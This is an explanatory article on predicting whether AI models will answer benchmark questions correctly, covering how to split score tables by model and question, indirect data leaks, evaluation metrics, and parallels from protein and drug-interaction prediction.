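# Splitting data for predictors of AI model success: held-out models and model-specific shortcuts

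## What an assessor predicts and what data it learns from

An assessor is a model that estimates the probability that another AI model, the subject model, will answer a given question correctly. Most assessors make this estimate before the subject model answers. Developers mostly summarise a subject model by its average score on a benchmark, a fixed collection of graded questions. An average of 78% doesn't show which questions the model got wrong, so assessors are meant to help people who want to rely on the model for a particular question.

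The data come from a score table with one row per subject model and one column per question. In the invented example below, 1 marks a right answer and 0 a wrong one. The last column shows each model's base rate, the share of questions it gets right.

| | Q1: add two numbers | Q2: name a capital | Q3: correct a sentence | Q4: prove a lemma | Q5: read a contract | Q6: explain a Welsh proverb | Base rate |
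|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5/6 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4/6 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3/6 |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

Someone who knew only the row and column totals could reconstruct most of this table, because the totals show that A is strong, D is weak, Q1 is easy and Q4 is hard. They would mispredict the results on the proverb, which C gets right and both stronger models get wrong. Real score tables have the same form but are much larger. For *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) built one from 14 OpenAI models and 37,529 reasoning questions.

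### The definition

The idea comes from Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), who in *Training on the Test Set* defined an assessor as an estimator of a conditional probability. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, write the definition out:

$$\hat{R}(r \mid \pi, \mu) \approx \Pr(R(\pi,\mu) = r)$$

Here $\pi$ is a profile of the subject model, $\mu$ is the question, $R(\pi,\mu)$ is the score the model gets on it, and $r$ is a value that score might take. The hat marks an estimate. When answers are either right or wrong, $r$ is 1 or 0, so the assessor only needs to predict the probability of a 1. The definition also covers other scores, such as the toxicity of a text or the size of a numerical error.

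Every cell in the table above already has a value, but the assessor predicts a probability because it works from descriptions of the model and the question. Many cells can share nearly the same description, and a well-founded prediction of 0.7 means that about 70 in 100 such cells hold a 1. Language models can also give different answers to the same question on different runs, which adds some real randomness.

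An assessor is a model that learns from the test results of another model, called the subject. This differs from the mistake usually called "training on the test set", in which a model learns from its own test questions and its score can no longer be trusted. These results should come from questions the subject did not train on. The subject may have memorised parts of its training data, so its results there would contain too few failures, and an assessor fitted to them would overestimate the subject's success on new questions. The assessor's developers must also hold back some of the subject's results to test the assessor.

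One alternative to an external predictor is to ask the subject model how sure it is. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that a system's confidence draws only on its own training data, whereas an external predictor can use test results from many systems. Recent experiments suggest that a model has little advantage in predicting its own success. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were 77.6% accurate and Qwen's were 78.2% accurate. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models for yes-or-no judgements of their own ability on six benchmarks. After adjusting for differences in base rate, they found that knowing which of two models was more confident on a question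 gave almost no information about which would do better on it.

### One assessor per model, or one for many

A specific assessor learns from a single row of the score table. Following Pacchiardi and colleagues, write $z_{j,i}$ for the result of model $m_j$ on question $q_i$, and $f(q_i)$ for a numerical description of the question. The assessor $h_\varphi$ has adjustable parameters $\varphi$, and training looks for the values that minimise

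$$\sum_{i} \ell\big(h_\varphi(f(q_i)),\, z_{1,i}\big)$$

for model 1. The loss $\ell$ penalises predictions that lie far from the result. With the common logarithmic loss, a prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the model succeeds and 2.30 if it fails.

A generic assessor learns from many rows at once and also receives model features $g(m_j)$, a description of the subject model:

$$\sum_{j}\sum_{i} \ell\big(h_\varphi(g(m_j), f(q_i)),\, z_{j,i}\big)$$

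Without $g$, the assessor would have to give Model A and Model D the same prediction on every question.

Builders have tried many descriptions of the question. Pacchiardi and colleagues mostly used embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. The preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) describes an assessor that uses 18 ratings of what a question demands, plus a rating of how hard its answer is to guess. Another assessor in the same study was a language model fine-tuned on the raw text of the questions.

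Describing the subject model is harder. In *Reject Before You Run*, Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) built what they believed to be the first assessor for language models, and gave it facts such as the model's identifier, architecture and number of parameters. Companies often keep such facts secret, and there is no standard format for them. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore described each model by its results on a small fixed set of reference questions, written as a string of 1s and 0s. If Q2 and Q6 were the reference questions in the table above, Model C would have the profile (1, 1) and Model D (0, 0). Models A and B would both have (1, 0), so these two questions are not enough to tell them apart. In the experiments, the assessor's performance stopped improving at around 100 reference questions.

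The main reason to pool models is to need fewer graded answers from each new one. In the main experiment of Pacchiardi and colleagues, a specific assessor needed 21,016 graded answers from each new model for training and another 5,254 for choosing among candidate assessors. Xiao and colleagues used close to 10,000 per model for training. Providers keep replacing old models, so anyone who relies on specific assessors has to collect a new set of graded answers with each release. A generic assessor that works from reference questions needs about 100 answers from the new model.

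Pooling can also improve the predictions, because other models' results contain information about which questions are hard. Xiao and colleagues compared one predictor trained on eight models' results with eight predictors trained on one model's results each. They matched the total number of training examples and steps, and the pooled predictor was more accurate by 2.22 percentage points on average. However, they tested it on models whose results it had trained on.

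### Predictors that read the answer

An assessor in the strict sense uses only the question. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025), in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, contrast it with a verifier, which checks an outcome after the fact. Xiao and colleagues train both kinds, giving each successive predictor more input. Their "answerless" predictor estimates $P(c \mid q)$, the chance of a correct answer $c$ given the question $q$. Their "answer-only" predictor also receives the bare answer, such as the letter chosen in a multiple-choice test. The full version receives the whole response, including its wording and reasoning.

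A predictor that sees a model's answer and knows the subject can check whether the answer is right. When Xiao and colleagues gave their two large models the responses, Qwen predicted both models' successes better than Llama did. They attributed this to Qwen's greater knowledge, as it scored 83.5% on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam they used, and Llama scored 78.3%. In a separate comparison of small predictors, adding only the answer letter raised accuracy by 7 percentage points for the pooled predictor and 4 points for the specific ones. Adding the full wording of the response raised accuracy further, perhaps partly because a hedge such as "I believe" suggests an error.

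A text's wording can also reveal which model wrote it. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, collected stories, news articles and op-eds from 34 models and asked frontier models to name the lab behind each text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. No tested model exceeded 35% for the other eight labs, and the usual guess for Moonshot's Kimi K3 was Claude. These figures do not apply directly to assessors that read exam answers, because exam answers are shorter and plainer than op-eds and most assessors are much worse at interpreting text than Opus 5.5. Xiao and colleagues still allowed for the risk when they measured how much a model's name contributes to prediction. They removed the name from the answer-only predictor, because a predictor given the full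 responses might have worked out the name from the phrasing.

A predictor that reads answers can be accurate because it checks them or because it recognises the model that wrote them, but only checking also works on an unfamiliar model. The benchmark *PredictaBoard*, by Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), bars assessors from using the subject model's outputs. Its designers wanted to rule out hidden reliance on the correct answers, to stop subject models from influencing the assessor, and to avoid generating answers that will predictably be wrong.

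### Three measures of a good prediction

Suppose an assessor makes the following predictions for Model C.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Result | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Model C has three successes and three failures, which make nine pairs. The success has the higher prediction in eight of them. In the ninth, the success (Q6) has a prediction of 0.4 and the failure (Q3) has 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

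AUROC measures only how well a predictor ranks successes above failures. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a predictor that assigns 0.51 to every success and 0.49 to every failure. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its probabilities are useless to someone who needs to know whether a model is 60% or 99% likely to be right.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between prediction and result, so lower is better:

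$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - z_i)^2$$

For the six predictions above, the squared distances are 0.01, 0.04, 0.36, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and their average is 0.15. The 0.51-and-0.49 predictor would score 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5.

Base rates distort comparisons of Brier scores between models. Predicting 1/6 for every answer by the weak Model D gives a Brier score of 0.14, slightly better than 0.15, without any knowledge of the questions. The effect can be very large in real data. Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.919 for the assessor on a tiny Google model that got 1.8% of answers right, and 0.917 on the largest GPT-3 model, which got 68.9% right, but the Brier scores were 0.005 and 0.125. *PredictaBoard* therefore prefers AUROC to the raw Brier score for comparing assessors across subject models of different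 accuracy.

Calibration error measures the gap between predicted probabilities and observed success rates. The usual procedure groups similar predictions, measures the gap in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose an assessor predicts 0.8 for ten questions and the model gets six right, then predicts 0.3 for ten others and the model gets three right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.1. A low calibration error alone doesn't show skill, because an assessor that always predicts the base rate has a calibration error of zero.

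Xiao and colleagues tested a predictor that ranked answers well but gave probabilities on the wrong scale. They applied a pooled predictor trained on MMLU to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and compared it with a specific predictor trained on TriviaQA itself. The pooled predictor had an AUROC of 0.896 and the specific one 0.895, but their calibration errors were 0.105 and 0.023. Adjusting the pooled predictor's probabilities with results from 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced its calibration error to 0.031.

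### Uses, and the problem of the next model

People build assessors to reject risky questions or pass them to a human, to route each question to the model most likely to handle it at an acceptable price, and to make evaluation cheaper by predicting results nobody has collected. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026), for example, uses a statistical model to predict scores on new questions. Zhou and colleagues tested rejection with GPT-3 on tasks such as reformatting dates. They rejected every question on which their assessor gave GPT-3 less than a 1% chance of success. This removed 5,340 questions, of which GPT-3 had failed 5,114. GPT-3's own confidence predicted success slightly better than the assessor did, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.916, but obtaining it required running GPT-3 first.

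The test behind those figures put each question in either the training data or the test data, but all 26 subject models appeared in both. Giving the assessor either a model's identifier or its number of parameters raised AUROC from about 0.87 to about 0.91, probably, as its builders note, because both indicate the model's scale and so its general level of success. An identifier doesn't help with a model that was not in the score table, however, and a pattern that held for these 26 models may fail for others. How much of this a test can expose depends on how its designers split the table. Because this test used the same models for training and testing, the AUROC of 0.91 doesn't show how well the assessor would predict a new model's success.

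## Four ways to split a table of models and questions

When an assessor predicts a test cell of the score table, its training data may contain other results for the same model, the same question, both or neither. Let $M$ be the set of models with at least one cell in the training data, and $Q$ the set of questions with at least one. A test cell $(m,q)$ falls under one of four regimes, depending on whether $m$ is in $M$ and whether $q$ is in $Q$.

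| Regime | Condition | Deployment it imitates | What the training data reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cells | $m \in M,\ q \in Q$ | Filling gaps in a benchmark that every model has partly taken | The model's base rate and the question's difficulty |
| New questions for known models | $m \in M,\ q \notin Q$ | A user puts a fresh question to a well-tested model | The model's base rate, strengths and weaknesses |
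| Known questions for new models | $m \notin M,\ q \in Q$ | Estimating a new release's results on an existing benchmark | How other models did on the same question |
| New questions for new models | $m \notin M,\ q \notin Q$ | A user puts a fresh question to a new release | Nothing directly |

The information in the last column is a leak only if the assessor wouldn't have it when used. If someone has run 30 models on 80% of a benchmark and wants estimates for the rest, they already know each model's base rate, so a random-cell test suits them. The same test would mislead someone who wants predictions for a model coming out next month, because they don't yet know its base rate.

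A model still counts as new if the assessor receives the model's answers to the reference questions, as long as the builders declare those answers and keep the model's other results out of training and selection. The builders would have to collect the same answers in deployment.

### What a random split gives away

Here is the invented table from the previous section with six of its 24 cells randomly set aside for testing. Question marks replace the hidden results.

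| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Share right in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ? | 0 | 4/5 |
| Model B | ? | 1 | 1 | ? | 1 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Model C | 1 | ? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/5 |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | ? | 0 | 0 | ? | 1/4 |
| Share right in training | 3/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | |

Every row and column still has training cells, so a predictor could ignore the text of the questions and average the row and column shares. For Model A on Q5, it would predict (0.80 + 0.33)/2, or 0.57. Its predictions for the three hidden successes are 0.57 (A on Q5), 0.88 (B on Q1) and 0.53 (C on Q2). For the three hidden failures, they are 0.54 (B on Q4), 0.46 (D on Q3) and 0.29 (D on Q6). The success has the higher prediction in eight of the nine pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 0.89.

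Now suppose Model D's whole row goes into the test set and the other three rows stay in training. The predictor can no longer use D's base rate, but it can still use the share of the other models that got each question right. A, B and C all got Q1 and Q2 right, so the predictor ranks those two questions equally and above the other four. D got only Q1 right. Counting the tie as half, the AUROC is 0.90. A predictor can therefore score high on a new model using only question difficulty.

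If Q5 and Q6 go into the test set instead, the predictor has only the models' base rates. It gives each model the same prediction on both questions, so it cannot rank the questions for any model. Its AUROC over all eight test cells is still 0.70, because stronger models get higher predictions. If both the model and the question are missing from training, the predictor has no base rate for either and must predict the same value everywhere, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Any higher AUROC has to come from the descriptions of the model and the question.

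In a table of realistic size, a random split almost never leaves a model or question entirely out of training. With 30 models and 20% of cells in the test set, a question is missing from training only if all 30 of its cells land in the test set, which has a probability of $0.2^{30}$, or about $10^{-21}$. On average, 24 of a question's 30 results stay in training.

### The same problem in biology

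Biologists ran into this problem earlier, because many of their predictors also take pairs as input, such as two proteins that may bind to each other. Park and Marcotte's 2012 paper *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions* sorts test pairs into three classes. In class C1 both proteins also occur in the training data, in C2 only one does, and in C3 neither does. C2 covers every pair with one new protein, because both members are the same kind of object. When the members differ in kind, such as a protein and a drug, either one could be the new one, so Park and Marcotte asked for four separate scores.

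Park and Marcotte ran seven prediction methods on large yeast and human datasets, and each method performed significantly differently on the three classes. C1 pairs made up more than 99% of each random test set, but only 19.2% of the roughly 240 million possible pairs of human proteins, with 49.2% in C2 and 31.6% in C3. The usual test therefore measured performance on about a fifth of the pairs that a general-purpose predictor would face. Park and Marcotte accepted random splits for people who only care about C1 pairs and state that limit.

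A later paper that used the same data, *Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences*, lists the scores. On the human data, one of the seven methods had an AUROC of 0.85 both under a random split and on C1, but 0.60 on C2 and 0.58 on C3. The scores drop partly because some proteins occur more often in the interacting training pairs than in the non-interacting ones. A predictor can learn which proteins these are without learning what makes two proteins bind. Park and Marcotte also built datasets that suppress this imbalance. On those, the same method scored 0.60 on both C1 and C2 and 0.57 on C3, so its whole advantage on C1 over C2 had come from the imbalance. Another method kept a small advantage, with 0.65 on C1 and 0.61 on C2. In a score table, the models' base rates create a similar imbalance.

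*Toward more realistic drug–target interaction predictions* (Pahikkala, Airola and colleagues, 2014) applied all four regimes to tables of drugs and the proteins they act on. The outcome was binding strength, so the paper used the concordance index, which extends AUROC to graded outcomes. The index is the chance that the predictor correctly orders two cells with different binding strengths. These are the results for two of the tables.

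| Test cells | 68 drugs, 442 proteins | 1,421 drugs, 156 proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Random cells | 0.883 | 0.793 |
| New drugs, known proteins | 0.748 | 0.736 |
| Known drugs, new proteins | 0.861 | 0.666 |
| New drugs, new proteins | 0.670 | 0.592 |

In both tables, the bigger loss came from the side with fewer members, which was drugs in the first table and proteins in the second. A third table, with 223 drugs and 95 proteins, didn't fit this pattern, because new proteins were easier to predict for than new drugs (0.894 against 0.852). Score tables usually have far fewer models than questions, but an assessor can't conclude from that alone that new models will be harder to predict for than new questions, and needs a test on each.

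The closest comparison to the choice facing builders of assessors comes from research on drugs that cause side effects when taken together. In *On the robustness of generalization of drug–drug interaction models*, Kpanou, Osseni and colleagues (2021) matched each kind of split to a use. A random split imitates a search for unrecorded interactions among drugs already in a database. A one-unseen split pairs a new drug with a known one, as when doctors want to know which drugs are safe to take with a newly approved one. A both-unseen split pairs two new drugs.

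They trained five kinds of neural network on two databases, with ten random divisions of the data for each split. DrugBank has about 192,000 drug pairs. In a random test set of 38,363 of these pairs, 38,341 had two drugs that both also appeared in training. The best network reached an AUROC of 0.999 on this test. On Twosides, a smaller database of side effects reported by clinicians, it reached 0.889. All five networks did significantly worse when one drug was new, and worse again when both were.

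The best network's predicted probability that didanosine and stavudine, two HIV drugs, together cause acidosis fell from 0.872 under the random split to 0.068 under the one-unseen split. Twosides did not list this interaction, but Kpanou and colleagues found support for it in the medical literature. They had picked such examples from pairs that scored at least 0.7 under the random split, so some fall was to be expected.

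The best method also depended on the split. Networks given a drug's structure as a string of characters did best under the random and one-unseen splits, while a network given it as a graph of atoms and bonds did best when both drugs were new. Someone who chose a method by its random-split score would not have picked the best one for pairs of new drugs.

Predictions don't always get worse for unseen rows. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Uncover miRNA-Disease Association by Exploiting Global Network Similarity*, predicted which microRNAs, short molecules that regulate genes, play a part in which diseases. Their AUROC was 0.8450 when they removed only the tested link from the training data, and 0.8449 when they removed every link of that microRNA. They had good measures of similarity between microRNAs, so the method could use the links of related microRNAs instead. It was less accurate for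 diseases without known links, which they attributed to the low similarity between most diseases. This suggests that an assessor's accuracy on a new model depends on whether the model's features are close to those of known models that behave like it.

The 2026 review *Graph-Based Machine Learning for Predicting Drug–Drug Interactions* reports that systematic experiments with unseen drugs remain uncommon and define "unseen" in different ways. It recommends reporting results separately for pairs with one unseen drug and pairs with two.

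### Separate sets of models and questions

To test new questions on new models, an assessor's builders have to divide both the rows and the columns of the score table. They also need three sets on each side, because they usually try many versions of an assessor before they settle on one. The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the models into training, validation and test models.
2. Divide the questions into training, validation and test questions, with the same division for every model.
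3. Train each candidate assessor on the training models' results on the training questions.
4. Choose the candidate that best predicts the validation models' results on the validation questions.
5. Collect the test models' answers to the reference questions, which come from the training questions, and score the chosen assessor on the test models' results on the test questions.

The validation step guards against a bias that grows with the number of candidates. If builders try hundreds of versions and report the best score, part of that score is luck. Pahikkala and colleagues showed this with 500 training pairs and a procedure that kept adding input features. The score soon rose well above the result on 10,000 independent test pairs when they used it both to choose features and to report performance. It stayed close to that result when they kept feature selection separate from the performance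 estimate.

The validation set also needs both new models and new questions. Otherwise the builders would choose the assessor that predicts best for familiar models, but the drug-interaction results show that a different method may be best for unfamiliar ones.

Pacchiardi and colleagues used this design in their study of reference questions. Part of their data came from HELM-Lite, a public collection of benchmark results, from which they kept 30 models and 4,285 questions scored as right or wrong. They assigned 18 models to training, 4 to validation and 8 to testing. They divided the questions at random, with 2,400 for training, 600 for validation and 1,285 for testing. Together, the two splits divide the score table into nine blocks.

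| | 2,400 training questions | 600 validation questions | 1,285 test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 training models | **43,200** | 10,800 | 23,130 |
| 4 validation models | 9,600 | **2,400** | 5,140 |
| 8 test models | 19,200 | 4,800 | **10,280** |

The table has 30 × 4,285 = 128,550 cells. The generic assessor uses the three blocks in bold, which hold 55,880 cells, or 43%. It also needs answers to 100 reference questions from each of the 8 test models and 4 validation models, which add 1,200 cells and bring the share to 44%. The final test covers 8% of the table.

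In general, if a share $a$ of the models and a share $b$ of the questions go into the test set, and validation is left aside, the table divides as follows:

$$\underbrace{(1-a)(1-b)}_{\text{training}} \qquad \underbrace{ab}_{\text{test}} \qquad \underbrace{a+b-2ab}_{\text{neither}}$$

Holding out a fifth of the models and a fifth of the questions leaves 64% of the cells for training and 4% for testing. The other 32% can't be used for either. Repeating the test with different divisions recovers some of this loss. Pahikkala and colleagues split drugs and proteins into three groups each and used each of the nine resulting blocks as the test set in turn. This tests every cell once, but it requires training nine predictors, each on only four ninths of the table. Such small training sets can make the final predictor look worse than it is.

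Pacchiardi and colleagues also used cells outside the bold blocks. They built specific assessors for comparison from the test models' results on the training and validation questions, which fill 24,000 cells. Cells outside the bold blocks also allow two easier tests of the same generic assessor without retraining. The 23,130 cells at the top right measure its performance on new questions for known models, and the 19,200 cells at the bottom left, minus 800 reference answers, do so on known questions for new models. Kpanou and colleagues saved training time by using one training set for both their one-unseen and both-unseen tests. Comparing the blocks helps to show whether an assessor performs poorly on new models or on new questions, although the 8 test models may be harder to predict than the 18 training models.

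New questions can also vary in how much they resemble the training questions. In the random split, test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues also tried putting whole datasets in the test set, such as all 1,557 questions on legal reasoning, and the predictions generally got worse. New models vary in a similar way, since they may or may not share a family or release period with the training models.

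### Indirect leaks

Even if a split keeps every test cell out of training, test results can still reach the assessor, for example through an estimate of how hard each question is. Suppose Model D in the small table is the test model, and the assessor receives the share of models that got each question right. When this share is computed from only A, B and C, it is 3/3 for both Q1 and Q2, and the AUROC for D is 0.90. Including D's own results changes the shares to 4/4 for Q1 and 3/4 for Q2, which breaks the tie and raises the AUROC to 1. The effect is weaker in a larger table, since each of 30 models moves a question's share by at most 1/30, but it always favours the assessor.

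Pacchiardi and colleagues avoided this leak. One of their methods for choosing reference questions used item response theory, which estimates question difficulty and model ability together from a table of scores. They gave it only the training models' results on the training questions. A new question has no results yet, so an assessor that needs this kind of difficulty estimate cannot make a prediction for it.

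Normalisation creates a similar problem. Builders often rescale features by an average, or compress a score table into a few numbers per model. If they do this before splitting the table, the test cells influence the training inputs. Pacchiardi and colleagues described questions by word frequencies, which they normalised on the training questions alone. Including the test questions would probably have done little harm, because word frequencies contain no results. Compressing the full score table is more serious, because the test results affect the compressed numbers.

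The choice of reference questions can also leak information about the test models. If builders pick the 100 questions that best predict the test models, they have fitted the assessor to those models. Pacchiardi and colleagues used validation models and questions to choose between ways of picking the reference questions. However, they settled on 100 questions after seeing that performance on the test set stopped improving at around that size. This small leak in an otherwise careful design probably changed little, because results near that size were almost the same.

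A test question that seems new may be a near-duplicate of a training question. For example, two arithmetic problems that differ only in their numbers may fall on opposite sides of the split, and the assessor can then predict one from the results on the other. Ru, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond unseen entities*, warn of the same problem in drug research, where a drug missing from the training data may closely resemble one that is there. Chen and colleagues treated two microRNA-disease links as near-duplicates if they involved the same disease and the two microRNAs had a similarity of at least 0.9, and this reduced their 242 links to 225 before testing. Builders of assessors could instead group similar questions and put each group entirely on one side of the split.

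Finally, a test on new questions can become a random-cell test if each model gets its own random division of the questions. Separate divisions cause no problem for a specific assessor, which learns from only one model. But once someone pools the data, a test question for Model A is probably a training question for Model B. With 30 models and a separate 80/20 division for each, a test question for one model would on average appear in the training data of about 23 of the other 29.

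### A fixed split without held-out models

*PredictaBoard*, the benchmark for assessors by Pacchiardi and colleagues, rules out this last problem by using the same split for all 41 models. It randomly divides 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, into training, validation and test sets. To test assessors on a different kind of question, it also applies those trained on MMLU-Pro, without further training, to all 5,761 questions of BIG-Bench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

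The designers combined four ways of turning a question into numbers with three standard learning methods, which gave 12 assessors for each model and 492 in total. On the MMLU-Pro test questions, most assessors performed close to chance, and only a few came near an AUROC of 0.7. The designers ranked pairs of a model and an assessor by how many questions the assessor could accept while keeping the model's error rate below a chosen limit. The best pairs on BIG-Bench-Hard were different from the best pairs on MMLU-Pro and accepted fewer questions.

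*PredictaBoard* doesn't hold out any models. Each of its 492 assessors is trained on one model's results and then predicts that model's results on new questions, in both datasets. The paper mentions assessors that work across several models as a possible extension. Because the questions are split the same way for all 41 models, researchers could test such assessors on the existing data by keeping some models' rows entirely out of training and validation.

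## How an assessor comes to rely on particular models

An assessor can learn any pattern that predicts the results in its training rows, including model-specific shortcuts, which are patterns that hold only for the models in those rows. For example, it may learn how often each model succeeds and which subjects each model is bad at. It can apply these patterns to the right model only if its input contains something that distinguishes the models.

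### Base rates

Suppose two models answer the same number of questions. Model A gets a share $a$ right and Model B gets a smaller share $b$ right. An assessor given only these two numbers predicts $a$ for every answer by A and $b$ for every answer by B. All its predictions for a single model are equal, so its AUROC within each model is 0.5.

The AUROC over the pooled results is higher. Pick one success and one failure at random from the two models' combined results. The success comes from A with probability $a/(a+b)$, and the failure comes from A with probability $(1-a)/(2-a-b)$. The assessor orders the pair correctly if the success comes from A and the failure from B, and wrongly if it is the other way round:

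$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{a(1-b)}{(a+b)(2-a-b)} \qquad P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{b(1-a)}{(a+b)(2-a-b)}$$

In all other pairs, both results come from the same model and the predictions tie, which counts as half. The AUROC is therefore $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,[P(\text{correct}) - P(\text{wrong})]$. Since $a(1-b) - b(1-a) = a - b$, this gives

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac12 + \frac{a-b}{2(a+b)(2-a-b)}$$

If two models answer 100 questions each, with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.5, they produce 140 successes and 60 failures, which make 8,400 pairs of one success and one failure. An assessor that always predicts a model's overall accuracy orders 4,500 pairs correctly and 500 wrongly, and ties on 3,400. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is (4,500 + 1,700)/8,400, or 0.74, although it uses no information about the questions.

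| Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | AUROC within each model | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

A ten-point gap between two models matters more near the top of the scale, because failures are rare there and most come from the weaker model.

The last row matches an example in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether a language model's certainty predicts correct answers. The example has ten answers to each of two questions, with nine right for the first and one right for the second. Scoring every answer to the first question 1 and every answer to the second 0 gives a pooled AUROC of 0.9, but these scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones within either question.

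Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a general formula for this effect. If the results fall into groups, the pooled AUROC is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of success-failure pairs that come from the same group. Each of Bulut's groups is one model's attempts at one problem, but the formula also works when each group is one model's row of the score table. In the example with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.5, $\lambda$ is 0.40, the AUROC within models is 0.5 and the AUROC between them is 0.9. When $k$ models answer the same questions, $\lambda$ is at most $1/k$, so in a pooled test of 30 models, at least 29 in every 30 pairs come from two different models.

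Bulut also measured how large the effect can be in real data, using differences in problem difficulty instead of differences in models' base rates. Earlier work had reported that a model's internal activity early in a solution predicts whether the solution will succeed. Bulut rebuilt one such predictor, which uses the activity after four tokens. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, but when Bulut compared only attempts at the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough variation in outcomes, the AUROC was 0.496, so the predictor had mostly detected which problems were hard.

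Whether this shortcut still works on a new model depends on which model features the assessor receives. An assessor that receives only model names has no base rate for a new model and has to use those of other models. An assessor that receives 100 reference answers from the new model can estimate its base rate. If 70 of them are right, the true rate is probably between about 61% and 79%. The assessor's pooled AUROC can then stay high on held-out models even if it can't predict which questions any of them will fail. Computing the AUROC separately for each model removes this advantage.

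### Memorised strengths

An assessor may also learn that Model A fails at law, which does help it choose between questions. Suppose the test has equally many law and maths questions, and the models have these success rates:

| | Law | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (in training) | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Model B (in training) | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Model C (new) | 90% | 30% | 60% |

All three models have the same base rate, so knowing base rates gives an AUROC of 0.5 even on pooled results. An assessor that has learned the four rates for A and B gets an AUROC of 0.81 within A and 0.71 within B, by the formula above, which also applies to two groups of questions. If the assessor then treats C like A, perhaps because the two have the same developer, it ranks C's maths answers above C's law answers and gets an AUROC of 0.19 on C, far worse than guessing.

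This problem appears only when the assessor is tested on a model with different strengths. Testing it on new questions for A and B would not expose the problem, because A's new law answers follow the same pattern as its old ones. Scoring A and B separately wouldn't either, because the pattern separates successes from failures within each model.

Xiao and colleagues found that their pooled predictor still scored 22% above random when given only the question. They attributed this to the predictor having learned the strengths, weaknesses and output patterns of various models.

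However, some of what an assessor learns about one model is true of most models. In ten MMLU subjects, the accuracies of the models that Xiao and colleagues trained on had a standard deviation of less than 5%. An assessor that learned one of these models' accuracy in such a subject would probably be about right for the others.

*Masked by Consensus* (2026) shows how such agreement can hide a lack of model-specific knowledge. The study trained probes, small predictors that read a language model's internal activity, to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. Probes that read a different model's activity did as well as probes that read the model's own activity on all the maths tasks, and on factual tasks for two of three models. This was partly because the models often succeeded and failed on the same questions. On questions where the models disagreed, probes that read the model's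 own activity had a small advantage on factual tasks and none in maths. A memorised weakness also harms an assessor most on questions where models disagree, so a test in which models mostly agree can hide the damage.

Pacchiardi and colleagues saw a possible sign of such damage when they tested their generic assessor on new models and new kinds of questions. They compared it with two simpler assessors, one that ignored differences between models and one trained only on the new model's 100 reference answers. In four of the seven tests with new kinds of questions, at least one of the simpler assessors did better. They concluded that the generic assessor had probably overfitted to its training data. The result can't be attributed to model-specific patterns alone, because the questions had changed too, and in most of those four tests every method predicted poorly.

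### How an assessor can recognise a model

An assessor can identify a model from its name or identifier. Some assessors turn the identifier into an ID embedding, a list of numbers learned for each model during training. These numbers can encode anything that helps predict that model's results. A model outside the training data has no trained embedding. It does have a name, but the name may be misleading, since a new release often shares most of its name with an older model that behaves differently.

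Reference answers can also identify a model, although they seem safer because any new model can supply them and they measure what it can do. A string of 100 right-or-wrong answers has $2^{100}$ possible patterns, or about $10^{30}$, and Pacchiardi and colleagues trained their HELM-Lite assessor on only 18 models. Five well-chosen questions, with 32 possible patterns, could in principle tell those models apart.

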